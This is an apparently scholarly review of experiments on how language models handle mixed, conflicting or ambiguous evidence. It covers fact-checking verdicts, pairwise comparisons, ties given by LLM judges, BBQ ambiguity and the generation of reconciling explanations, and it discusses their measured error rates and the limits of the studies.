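Voting among models accounts for some of the panel's errors. Complete votes exist for 27 of the 28 mixed claims on which the panel overcommitted. All three models agreed on 14 of these claims, and on the other 13 two models outvoted a third that had declined to take a side. One of the 13 was the claim that waving the British flag will result in arrest for breach of the peace. According to the evidence, people can't be arrested for this in general, but the police in Northern Ireland have treated putting up loyalist flags in mixed areas as a matter of public order. One model called the evidence mixed, and the other two called the claim refuted. A good conditional verdict could have taken its condition directly from the evidence, but none of the four labels allowed for one.

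If the panel had returned a mixed verdict whenever any member did, its overcommitment on mixed claims would have fallen from 18.7% to 10%, but its accuracy on one-sided claims would also have fallen, from 78% to 67%.

The ranking of models changed on a second test set, VitaminC-Mixed. Xu built it by joining pairs of Wikipedia sentences, one supporting a claim and the other refuting it, so that the combined evidence is mixed. On this set, gpt-oss-120b overcommitted least, on 24% of the mixed claims, while the other three models overcommitted on 36% to 38%. Three of the four models overcommitted more often on insufficient evidence than on mixed evidence, by 4, 12 and 20 percentage points.

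These figures are harder to interpret because the paired sentences come from an article before and after an edit. Suppose the earlier version reports 40 deaths and the later one reports 60. A model that accepts the claim "more than 50 people died" may be trusting the update, which would be correct if the question is about the latest count. Xu did not measure how many of the conflicts are updates and treats the set as a stress test, so the rates on this set are not a second estimate of how often models overcommit.

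### How much the prompt matters

When the panel could choose only "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information", it took a side on 88.7% of the mixed claims. That rate fell to 18.7% when the prompt offered a mixed label, but the prompt also argued for the label at length, so the option alone may not explain the whole fall. Xu then tested the four newer models with less encouragement to use the label.

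With a neutral prompt that only listed the same four labels and briefly explained each, overcommitment on mixed claims rose to 63.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 64.4% for Claude Sonnet 5, 63.1% for gpt-oss-120b and 59.3% for Mistral Small 4. An intermediate prompt kept a proper definition of the mixed label and the instruction not to reduce mixed cases to "refutes", but dropped the list of situations and the worked examples. GPT-5.6 Terra did as well with this prompt as with the full one, and Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly, but not significantly, worse. The two open-weight models did much worse, with overcommitment rising to about 62% for gpt-oss-120b and 47% for Mistral Small 4.

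Xu therefore describes the rates in the table as a lower bound on what an ordinary prompt would produce. This is reasonable, but the neutral rates probably reflect more than reluctance to give a mixed verdict. AVeriTeC's mixed label also covers claims that are true but misleading, and a model that hasn't been told this could sensibly call such a claim supported. Part of the increase may come from models not knowing what the label covers.

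The neutral prompt also appears to have reduced false mixed verdicts, by 15 percentage points for Mistral Small 4, 9 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 3 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2 for gpt-oss-120b. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this change. It reports that false mixed verdicts fall under the neutral prompt, which matches the negative signs in its table of changes from the full prompt, but according to its discussion of the table, the full prompt produced fewer. The first reading seems right, because of how the table defines a change and because a prompt that includes arguments for a label will tend to make that label more common everywhere. If so, the full prompt reduced overcommitment but added a fairly small number of false mixed verdicts. It prevented 51 overcommitments and added 9 false mixed verdicts for GPT-5.6 Terra, and prevented 57 and added 15 for Mistral Small 4. Xu has published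 the raw outputs, so anyone can check the direction.

### Could the models identify the conflict?

A model might overcommit because it overlooks one side of the evidence, or because it identifies both sides and picks one anyway. To tell these apart, Xu gave each model the same claim and evidence in a new conversation that didn't mention verdicts or fact-checking, and asked whether the evidence contained both material support for the claim and material refutation of it. The model had to quote a passage for each side, and a side without a quotation counted as absent.

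Xu set three conditions in advance for trusting this probe. A model had to find two sides in at least 70% of the claims it had itself labelled mixed, and in fewer than half of the one-sided claims it had judged correctly. It also had to find two sides clearly more often in the mixed claims on which it had overcommitted than in those one-sided claims. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 met all three conditions. The other two models, gpt-oss-120b (56%) and Mistral Small 4 (54%), failed the first, so the question remains open for them.

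GPT-5.6 Terra could quote evidence for both sides of 29 of the 44 mixed claims on which it had overcommitted to one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 could do so for 28 of 45. On one-sided claims they had judged correctly, the models reported two sides only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively, so a general tendency to answer yes can't explain the result.

Xu acknowledges that this doesn't establish that the models had noticed the conflict while writing the verdict, because the probe directs attention to something the original task may not have brought up. Finding evidence on both sides also doesn't mean judging the two sides equal. A person could quote the qualification about lung patients and still think that "refutes" is the best single word for the claim about face masks. The prompt had told the models not to do this, so such a verdict breaks the instructions, but it doesn't necessarily show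 confusion about the evidence.

A second experiment provides similar evidence from within the fact-checking task. Each model listed the items for and against a claim, then received that list along with the claim and evidence and gave a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still overcommitted on 27 mixed claims, and in 18 of them its list contained items that opposed its verdict. The same was true for 23 of the 33 claims on which Claude Sonnet 5 overcommitted. The proportion was lower for gpt-oss-120b (27 of 58) and Mistral Small 4 (13 of 37). When a list contained opposing items, there were typically two.

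Xu looked for the moment of decision in the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, the words or word fragments from which it builds its answer. If the model had nearly chosen "conflicting", that word should have a substantial probability where the model writes its verdict. Xu first had the model answer with a single letter, but the leading alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and word fragments, so the probabilities did not compare the verdicts. Returning to the usual answer format solved that problem. In 279 answers from gpt-oss-120b, the chosen verdict always had a probability of at least 0.99998. In the 57 cases where the model overcommitted on mixed evidence, "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely tokens.

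These probabilities are weak evidence of how firmly the model rejected a mixed verdict. The required format put the reasoning before the verdict, so the model had already stated its conclusion in prose and only repeated it in the verdict. If a mixed verdict was ever likely, it was earlier in the response.

The panel's stated confidence was not much more informative. It was fairly well calibrated on one-sided claims but averaged 0.90 on overcommitments and 0.93 on correct directional verdicts. Withholding directional verdicts with confidence below 0.90 reduced overcommitment on mixed claims from 18.7% to 10.7%, but also cut the share of one-sided claims that the panel judged correctly from 78% to 65%.

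### When one-sided evidence gets a mixed verdict

The models that overcommitted least also gave the most false mixed verdicts. The panel and Mistral Small 4 labeled 17% and 18% of one-sided claims mixed, while gpt-oss-120b, which overcommitted most, labeled only 4% mixed. This suggests that the models differ partly in how readily they use the mixed label, not only in how well they tell mixed evidence from one-sided evidence. Mistral Small 4 also had the lowest accuracy on one-sided claims, 68%, so its low rate of overcommitment doesn't make it the best fact-checker of the four.

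Whether false mixed verdicts are a smaller problem than overcommitment depends on how common mixed claims are. More than half of Xu's sample is mixed, but the AVeriTeC development set, from which the one-sided claims come, has only 38 mixed claims and 35 insufficient ones among 500. If the rates in the table held across that whole set, GPT-5.6 Terra would overcommit on about 14 claims and give false mixed verdicts on about 38. The figures would be about 18 and 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 15 and 77 for Mistral Small 4. Only gpt-oss-120b would overcommit more often than it gave false mixed verdicts, on about 28 claims against 17. These estimates are rough because the sample has equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, while refuted claims are much more common in the full set. With the neutral prompt, overcommitment would be the more frequent error for all four models. A prompt written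 to prevent one error can therefore easily make the other more frequent.

The experiment in which models listed the evidence for and against before giving a verdict shows the same trade-off.

| Model | Overcommitment on mixed claims, before → after listing | False mixed verdicts, before → after listing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% → 18.0% | 9% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% → 22.1% | 5% → 8% |
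| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% → 38.9% | 4% → 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% → 25.0% | 18% → 13% |

GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 fewer overcommitments but gave 11 more false mixed verdicts. Much of its apparent improvement came from using the mixed label more often, whether or not the evidence was mixed. For gpt-oss-120b, listing removed 14 overcommitments and added no false mixed verdicts, so the model seems to have become better at telling whether evidence is mixed. The increase in false mixed verdicts for Claude Sonnet 5 and both changes for Mistral Small 4 are small enough to be due to chance.

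Listing also led to new overcommitments. Mistral Small 4 corrected 14 of its original 32 overcommitments but ended with 37, so it must have taken a side on about 19 claims where it previously hadn't. Xu ran each condition only once, so some of the new overcommitments and corrections may be ordinary variation between runs.

Xu also had a separate model divide each claim into parts and judge the evidence for each one. If the evidence for any part was mixed, the panel's directional verdict was changed to a mixed one. This check flagged 13 of the panel's 28 overcommitments, but also 21 of the 100 one-sided claims. One of these was that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime. The evidence overwhelmingly supported the claim, but the checker called a peripheral part of it mixed. Another was that Nigeria had spent 29 of its 60 years under military rule. The evidence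 gave periods of 13 and 16 years, which add up to 29, but the checker marked one of the ranges as mixed, perhaps because no source stated the total.

In both cases the checker treated a minor gap as a conflict. A model that examines every part of a claim will often find something to qualify, and a rule that counts all qualifications equally will label some well-supported claims as mixed. The check gave useful information, beyond the panel's confidence, about which directional verdicts to distrust. However, filtering verdicts with both was not reliably better than using confidence alone.

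### Whether the gold labels are right

All of these error rates assume that the gold labels are correct, but Xu's preprint has no completed human review to confirm them. The plan was for two people to judge independently whether the evidence for each claim was really mixed. They completed only a trial round of 20 claims, in which one reviewer selected three claims as mixed and the other selected two, and they had none in common.

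They therefore agreed on 15 of the 20 claims, all of which both had rejected. Because each reviewer rejected nearly everything, chance alone would produce about 78% agreement. The agreement score is

κ = (0.75 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ −0.14,

which is slightly worse than chance. Twenty claims can't show how many of the 150 mixed labels are wrong. But if two people with the same written guidelines can't agree on which claims have mixed evidence, then a model's disagreement with the dataset is weaker evidence of a mistake than the word "overcommitment" suggests.

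One annotator also read the 20 claims without their evidence and found 9 too underspecified to be true or false. Four gave no time at which they were supposed to hold, and another four used a word such as "secure" or "unfair" without a standard for applying it. The best response to these claims might be a conditional verdict or a request for the missing fact. Entrants in the AVeriTeC competition received each claim's publication date, which might have supplied some of the missing times, but Xu's prompt contained only the claim and the evidence.

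The rates also varied with the company that hosted the model. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b with the same prompt on two hosting services, and the verdicts matched on only 217 of 279 claims. On the mixed claims that both runs covered, overcommitment was 48.3% on one service and 38.8% on the other. The confidence intervals overlap, and without repeated runs on each service it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the hosting. Still, a gap this large for a single model is reason to doubt small differences between models.

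### Claims from users, on a five-point scale

*Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study by the fact-checking platform Lenz, shows how often models use a middle verdict on 997 claims that the platform's users wanted checked. Five systems with web search judged each claim as true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false or false, gave a short justification, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The prompt defined "mixed" as having both accurate and inaccurate elements.

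| System | True or false | Mostly true or mostly false | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 12% | 4% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 43% | 44% | 12% |
| Grok 4.5 | 77% | 21% | 3% |

(Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding. Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 140 claims for which Claude Fable 5 had returned no valid verdict.)

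The systems gave the verdict "mixed" in 306 of 4,985 answers, or about 6%. They showed no sign of drifting towards the centre of the scale, as a model trained to minimise squared error might. But they differed greatly in how often they qualified a verdict. Sonar Deep Research used one of the three middle labels for more than half of the claims, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used one for about a sixth of the same claims.

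The models' rare use of "mixed" is not evidence that they overcommitted. Nobody has labelled the claims with correct verdicts, so the study can measure disagreement but not error. Most of the claims may have been simply true or false, and Lenz had rewritten them to remove ambiguous phrasing, which probably left fewer that called for a mixed or conditional verdict.

The systems disagreed most in the middle of the scale. At least three of the five chose "mixed" for 30 claims, but all five did so for only two of these. When the majority answer was "true", all five agreed 54% of the time. *Beyond Benchmarks* offers two explanations: claims with a clear answer are easier to judge, and the systems may draw the boundaries between labels differently. The second is a serious reason not to read much into any one label. The prompt distinguished "minor caveats" from a mixture of accurate and inaccurate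 elements, and reasonable people could disagree about which applies to a claim that is four-fifths right.

The scale also had no label for insufficient evidence and no option to abstain, so a system that found no evidence still had to choose a verdict. Lenz left these out because users who want a claim checked gain nothing from a refusal, and because some models refuse much more readily than others. When the systems checked a claim that a particular album is available only as MP3 files, with no lossless copy, each of the five chose a different one of the five labels. If some of them couldn't find out, they could show it only through a low confidence score, and such scores were rare. Even for "mixed", 46% of the answers came with a confidence of 9 or 10.

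Lenz runs a fact-checking service, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that people shouldn't rely on a single model. The study reduces this concern by comparing labels directly, without a model as judge, and by making its data public. Lenz also tried to keep its own pages out of the search results, but they appeared in 39 of 5,000 runs, and in 10 of those the system cited Lenz's verdict on the claim it was judging.

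Another claim in the set was "Chickens existed before chicken eggs existed". Two systems answered "mixed", and the others answered "true", "mostly false" and "false". The answer depends on whether a chicken egg is an egg laid by a chicken or an egg that contains one, so a conditional verdict would serve the user better than any of the five labels. A system could still state the condition in its justification. Lenz has published the justifications, and Xu has published the models' raw answers. No one seems to have counted how many of the justifications contain a condition, or how many of those conditions have any support in the evidence.

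## Experiments that compare two statements or two items

A model that sees a pair of statements can give answers that make no sense for a single claim. Asked whether a parcel came on Tuesday or on Thursday, it can pick a day, call the two statements equally credible (a tie), say they are compatible, or reply that the answer depends on something neither statement mentions. It can also reject both, since the parcel may have come on Wednesday. Logicians call such statements contraries, because they can't both be true but can both be false. Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true. Most experiments allow only some of these five answers, which limits what they can show.

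### One true statement and one false

In *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies* (2026), Catalán Gris and Gerdes tested GPT-5.2 on 235 true statements from 11 syntax articles in the journal *Glossa* and a false counterpart of each. One true statement is that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, take a subject in the absolutive case. Its false counterpart substitutes another grammatical case, the ergative. The model judged the statements one at a time, in batches of ten, and in pairs.

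When GPT-5.2 judged statements one at a time, it rejected 92% of the false ones but also 48% of the true ones, for an accuracy of 72%. Catalán Gris and Gerdes attribute this to caution more than to a lack of knowledge. When it judged statements in batches, it rejected only 31% of the true ones but accepted 19% of the false ones, up from 8%, so its accuracy rose only to 75%. The prompts may explain part of the change, because only the batch prompt included an instruction to allow for interpretations that depend on a theoretical framework.

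When statements were shown in pairs, the model had to name the more accurate one. It picked the true statement 81% of the time when it came first and 78% when it came second. As the researchers point out, these figures aren't directly comparable with the 72%, because picking the better of two statements is an easier task. A model might assign the true statement a 40% chance of being right and the false one 10%. It would reject both if it judged each one alone, but would still choose correctly between them.

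One can make a fairer comparison by using the model's separate verdicts to choose a statement from each pair, and tossing a coin whenever the two verdicts are the same. The expected accuracy is the average of the share of true statements accepted and the share of false ones rejected:

(52.0% + 92.3%) / 2 ≈ 72%.

Showing the statements together therefore added about 6 to 9 percentage points. The gain was 3 to 7 points when the false statement was a plain negation of the true one. Much of the gain may arise because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't record how close the decision was, while a comparison can use that information.

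The experiment also included pairs of unrelated true statements, which have no right answer. GPT-5.2 could mark each statement true or false separately, but it had to prefer one, and it chose the second 61% of the time. Catalán Gris and Gerdes conclude that forced comparison leads the model to hallucinate a superiority based on style or grammar. But their prompt asked it to explain why one statement was superior or why both failed, and did not mention that both might be right, so the reasons it invented are weak evidence of what it would do without that instruction. Catalán Gris and Gerdes report the model's preferences, but not how often it marked both statements true.

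The effect of order is unclear. With one true and one false statement, the model did slightly better when the true one came first, but with two true statements it favoured the second. The researchers report that the model preferred plain negations when both statements were false versions of the same claim. But under their own definition of accuracy, the scores in their table would mean the model favoured whichever version came first.

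These results may not extend far beyond syntax. The study tested one model, in English, on claims from one journal. "True" here means that a peer-reviewed article makes the claim, and linguists who hold different theories may disagree about it. Taking a sentence out of its article may also have removed a qualification. GPT-5.2 could not answer "true in some frameworks", so it may have answered "false" to some statements it would have accepted conditionally. It would probably reject far fewer true statements about boiling points or the weight of trucks. The finding most likely to hold elsewhere is that how readily a model accepts a statement depends on how the statement is presented.

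### Missed conflicts and false alarms

A model comparing two passages can miss a conflict between them or report one where there is none. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, measured both errors in sets of documents like those a system might look up before answering a question. They used a language model to insert contradictions into 1,167 sets and left 700 sets unaltered. Each tested model then answered yes or no to whether a set contained conflicting information, either directly or after reasoning step by step.

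| Model | Prompt | Real conflicts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Direct | 70% | 5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Step by step | 43% | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Direct | 96% | 1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Step by step | 66% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Direct | 47% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Step by step | 80% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct | 99% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Step by step | 70% | 22% |

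(The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and sample sizes.)

Every model missed far more conflicts than it invented. Reasoning step by step helped the Claude models but made Llama 3.3 70B much worse. All four models are from 2024, so the rates are probably out of date. A miss doesn't show that a model reconciled the passages, because the model may not have detected the disagreement.

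Conflicts between two documents were the easiest to detect. Llama 3.3 70B found 89% of them with the direct prompt, while no model found even half of the conflicts within a single document.

Gokul and colleagues also tested what they call conditional contradictions, in which a third document makes two others incompatible. In their prompt's example, the Smith family always takes winter vacations in tropical places according to one document, and skis every winter according to another. Both can be true until a third document adds that the family takes only one vacation a year. This is the reverse of the second parcel, where an added fact makes two conflicting statements compatible. The labels for these cases are doubtful, because human annotators saw a conflict in only 17 of 40, and in the example shown in the paper's table, the two supposedly incompatible documents have identical text.

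A more recent study suggests that models find it harder to locate conflicting statements in a text than to judge whether two given statements conflict. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, asked 14 open models to extract every pair of conflicting clauses from two accounts of the same event or topic. The best, Gemma-4-31B, scored 48.6% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly reported pairs. Even small models did much better when the researchers supplied the relevant sentences and asked whether those sentences conflicted. Most experiments described here also give the model the two statements, and so remove much of the difficulty.

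Whether two statements conflict can be debatable. In an example from Hossain and Karmaker, an administration said a policy would reduce household costs but acknowledged that it could increase costs for some households. They label these statements incompatible. But costs could fall for most households and rise for a few, so a model could reasonably reconcile the statements using a condition already in the text. Under their label, that sound conditional verdict would count as a missed conflict.

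### When the question decides

Whether two statements conflict can also depend on the question being asked. Canby, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference*, give the example of "Jack is working in the park" and "Jack is sleeping in the park". A typical dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text supports or contradicts another, would label these a contradiction. But if the question is "Where is Jack?", the sentences agree, because both place him in the park. Similarly, the two statements about the parcel agree on whether it came but conflict on when.

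This label also depends on assumptions. Jack could work in the morning and sleep in the afternoon, or there could be two people called Jack. Annotators who label the pair a contradiction assume that both sentences describe one person at one time, which is usually what a speaker would mean. A model that added a second Jack to reconcile the sentences would be doing the same thing as when it adds a second parcel.

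Canby and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models on four datasets, with and without the question. The question's effect was clearest on pairs of biographies, one from Wikipedia and one written by a language model. For example, two biographies might agree about an actor's profession but disagree about his date of birth. Given no worked examples, the models averaged 79% with the question and 67% without it, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

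This drop on the biographies is partly due to how the dataset is built. Each pair has 28 questions on average, often with different correct answers, so a model that doesn't know the question can't get them all right. Even if it gave the most common answer for every pair, with ties resolved in its favour, it would reach only 75%. The best reply without a question might be "it depends on what you're asking", but the models had to choose one of two labels. Removing the question lowered the score by only 2 points on a dataset of yes-or-no opinions, where the question was already clear from each passage.

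The researchers also tried having a model answer the question from each document separately and then compare the two answers. This can make documents that agree appear to conflict. If one document says that the only girl in the class won the track meet, and another says that Charlotte, the only girl in the class, won it, the answers may be "the only girl in the class" and "Charlotte". A model given only those answers has no evidence that they refer to the same person.

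### Ties between two answers

Some developers who use a language model as a judge let it call a tie between two answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared two ways of judging with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, largely because it used only about 20 different scores. When it saw both answers together and could reply A, B or TIE, it called a tie only 3.9% of the time.

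Most of the ties that disappeared were between answers that really differed, according to the study's reference scores. Those scores favored one answer in 3,662 of the pairs that had tied, and GPT-5 chose that answer in 78.5% of these when it saw the two together. In the other tied pairs, roughly 520 or 7% of the whole set, the reference scores favored neither answer. The true number of ties was therefore probably at least twice what GPT-5 reported, which means it picked a winner too often even though it could declare a tie.

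The wording of the instructions can change how often models declare a tie. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash pairs of answers in which one answer displayed sources or citations. In some pairs the content was the same, so a tie was correct. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 still chose the answer with citations 86% of the time on one set of questions, and the other two models did so about half the time. Prompts that told the models to ignore citations largely removed this preference and produced more ties.

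Those prompts also produced ties where human annotators saw a difference. In another set of 100 pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the answer that included citations omitted or weakened a necessary step in the reasoning. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. When the prompt put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a tie in 28.5% of its judgments and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 21%. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer only 2% of the time. Zhao and colleagues call this a loss of resolution. It resembles the false mixed verdicts that Xu found for single claims, but not all of these ties are mistakes, since a tie is reasonable when both answers are correct and the prompt puts correctness first.

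In a third group of pairs, the answers differed only in how specific they were, and both the annotators and the models mostly called ties. A high rate of ties can therefore mean that a judge is careful, is following a strict prompt, or can't detect a difference.

Some published "ties" are changes of preference between two runs rather than verdicts that two texts are equal. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) asked models to compare texts for relevance and counted a tie whenever a model changed its preference after the order was swapped. This happened in about 24% to more than 45% of cases, depending on the model. Gemma was right in 89% of the cases where its choice stayed the same. A user who asked only once would see a confident preference and could not tell that the reverse order would have changed it. Because such position bias is common, researchers often run both orders and combine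 the results, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes.

### Two people and an unclear "it"

The most widely used test with two ambiguously described people is BBQ, which measures social bias. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) describes the format and adapts the test for the Philippines. A short text introduces two people from different social groups, and a question asks which of them fits a description. For example, the text might say that a young man and an old man both tried to book a taxi by phone, and the question might ask who had trouble with the phone. The model can name either person or answer "unknown". In the ambiguous version, "unknown" is correct because the text doesn't give the answer. The clear version adds a sentence or two that gives it.

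*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) shows how strongly a prompt can affect these answers. With no principles in its prompt, the base model answered only 25.7% of ambiguous questions correctly, so it usually named a person when it should have said "unknown". Adding a set of safety principles raised its accuracy on ambiguous questions to 92.4% but lowered its accuracy on clear questions from 86.9% to 48.8%. A version trained to reflect on its principles, when given a harmful set, scored 98.2% on ambiguous questions and 10.8% on clear ones. The paper attributes these shifts to more frequent "unknown" answers. A developer who tested only ambiguous questions would mistake a model that almost always answers "unknown" for one with excellent judgment.

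Reasoning before answering can also change a model's score greatly. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), a small DeepSeek model scored 84.3% on ambiguous BBQ questions when it reasoned first and 26.1% when it did not.

Other experiments rule out uncommitted answers by design. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) removed the "unknown" option from BBQ so that a model had to reveal which group it favours. *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (2025) gave models sentences with two possible readings, varied the order of the readings, and required the answer 1 or 2 without commentary. It excluded responses that didn't pick a reading from its analysis, so an answer of "it depends" would not have counted.

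A hedge can also disappear when researchers code a free-text answer. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025) used the sentence "The shoemaker glued the leather to the sole and inspected it" and asked whether "it" could refer to the shoe. The model answered yes, then added that there could be other referents "depending on the broader context". The study coded answers only as yes or no. The hedge also added little, since the sentence already offers two other referents, the leather and the sole.

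*It Depends* (2025) keeps more of this information by sorting five models' responses to questions with ambiguous references into refusals, attempted answers, hedges and requests for clarification. These categories could show how often models hedge, but they don't separate hedges based on a real ambiguity from those based on an invented condition. No comparable experiment has been found for objects, such as a truck and a boat.

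### What models give as reasons

Several researchers have read the reasons that models gave for their choices, but none of the studies described here counted how often those reasons included invented conditions. Zhao and colleagues searched the judges' explanations for words about sources and citations. Nearly all the explanations for choosing an answer with citations contained such words, often in praise of the answer as better supported or easier to verify. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) examined the reasoning of five open models on BBQ for social bias.

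*Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman, 2024) reports an early example of what such a count might include. In its experiment, two versions of ChatGPT explained how two claims were related and then rated their consistency from 0 to 10, a hundred times per pair. In one pair, the claims were that scientists had conclusively demonstrated the theory of evolution and that the earth is flat. In one response, ChatGPT 3.5 rated these claims 0, arguing that if evolution had been demonstrated, it was logical to conclude that the earth was not flat. The earth isn't flat, but that doesn't follow from evolution. The model had turned a fact from outside the pair into a conditional that linked the two claims. The researchers call its rating "logically misguided but still defensible".

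ChatGPT 4 made a subtler mistake with "Flat planets have red skies" and "The earth is flat". It described the implication that the earth has a red sky as possible but not certain, and rated the consistency of the two claims 5. If both claims are true, the earth certainly has a red sky. That conclusion conflicts only with a third claim, that the sky is blue, so it gives no reason to call the first two inconsistent with each other. Huntsman and colleagues say the lower ratings for this pair came from correctly identifying a conditional relationship, but that relationship, though real, doesn't justify a lower rating.

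More recent models can also support a wrong verdict with an invented reason. Catalán Gris and Gerdes report that GPT-5.2 accepted the false claim that some intransitive verbs in Samoan take an ergative subject, reasoning that ergative marking is split or optional. According to their gold label, Samoan has no such exception for these verbs. If the label is right, this reason is close to an invented condition, because the supposed exception made the claim seem true. The model was judging a single statement, not a pair. The researchers chose the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often models give such reasons.

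## Experiments on supplying missing context

To invent a condition unprompted, a model has to think up missing context, volunteer it, and fail to detect that nothing supports it. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately. The clearest results come from experiments in which researchers told models to invent something, but these are the least informative about what a model does when asked only which of two statements is true.

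### Reconciling two statements on request

"Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" seem to conflict, but both can be true if Cassie has the daily chore of buying coffee for her coworkers. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) asked 13 models for explanations like this one. They told the models in the prompt that the contradiction was only apparent and asked them to resolve it. This is like asking a model how both statements about the parcel could be true, which practically invites it to add a second parcel.

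The pairs came from a dataset for natural language inference in which 100 people had labelled each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Chan and colleagues kept the 275 pairs for which "contradiction" was the most common label. The annotators were not unanimous on any of these pairs, and on average only 62% of them chose "contradiction". One pair consists of "The National Football League semifinals are set" and "They were unable to disclose when the dates would be set". Seventy annotators called this a contradiction, but the sentences could both be true if the organisers had fixed the dates and promised their sponsors not to announce them yet.

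A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, then scored each explanation with the same three labels. An explanation succeeded if it passed two checks:

1. It had to be coherent, meaning that it did not contradict the first statement.
2. It had to be effective, meaning that the second statement followed from the first statement and the explanation together. "Followed" here means that a reader would conclude that the second statement was most likely true.

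Only the 195 pairs that the judge itself had called contradictory counted towards the scores.

These checks require a more specific invention than compatibility does. "There were two parcels" makes the two statements about the parcel compatible, but it would fail the second check because it doesn't imply that anything came on Thursday. "A second parcel came on Thursday" would probably pass both. Repeating that the parcel came on Thursday would fail the first. Neither check tests whether the explanation is true or has any support. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a later stage to compare the candidate explanations with evidence.

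| Model | Success when answering directly | Success when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 11% | 16% |

The models' explanations avoided contradicting the first statement more often than they accounted for the second. Across all 13 models and both modes, between 66% and 91% of explanations were coherent, and between 18% and 79% were effective. Even the best models failed on more than a third of pairs that many people had not considered contradictory. The odds of success fell by about 13% for every additional 10 annotators who had labeled a pair contradictory.

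Every model succeeded more often when it reasoned before answering, though the gain was less than two points for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma-4-31B. Among the answers with reasoning, however, doubling the length was associated with 44% lower odds of success, after controlling for the model and the number of annotators who had called the pair contradictory. Chan and colleagues suggest that the models may be overthinking. Some pairs may also have been harder in ways that the annotators' labels don't capture, leading the models to spend longer on them.

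The success rates are approximate because people disagree about what counts as a successful explanation. Two of the researchers independently labelled 104 explanations and agreed only moderately (κ = 0.43). The judge agreed with each of them slightly less (0.37 and 0.39). On the 79 explanations where the two researchers agreed, the judge gave the same verdict 82% of the time.

Chan and colleagues also turned the checks into a training reward for a small model, Qwen3.5-2B. The model earned 1 point for an effective explanation that the first statement already implied and 0.5 for one that was merely consistent with that statement. It lost a point for an explanation that led to a contradiction. The model could thus earn half the maximum reward by inventing a fact that nothing in the input supported. The training had some benefit elsewhere, raising accuracy on a set of murder mysteries from 38%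 to between 41% and 43%, depending on the training settings. This benchmark can't measure whether the model also became more likely to invent facts without being asked.

### Making odd sentences sensible

A single sentence can also lack the context it needs to make sense. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) took 200 strange sentences from five datasets and had two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, write a short context in which each sentence could make sense. Sixteen crowdworkers rated how much sense the sentences made from 1 to 7, first alone and then with a context. The average rating rose from 3.87 to 5.33 with Phi's contexts and from 3.85 to 5.38 with Llama's.

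"The thunderstorm runs the portrait", for example, rose from 1 to 6 with either model's context. Phi wrote a fantasy in which storms bring objects to life, while Llama described flashes of lightning that made the things in a portrait appear to run. Neither model's context helped with 38 of the sentences, including "The posterity conducts the origin".

The ratings were noisy. The correlation between two workers' rankings of the sentences was only 0.16, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Each worker also rated a sentence both before and after reading a context written to make sense of it, so some may have felt that the second rating ought to be higher. Contexts lowered the ratings of sentences that had made perfect sense alone, which suggests some drift towards the middle of the scale, but that drift can't explain why the average rating rose by about a point and a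 half.

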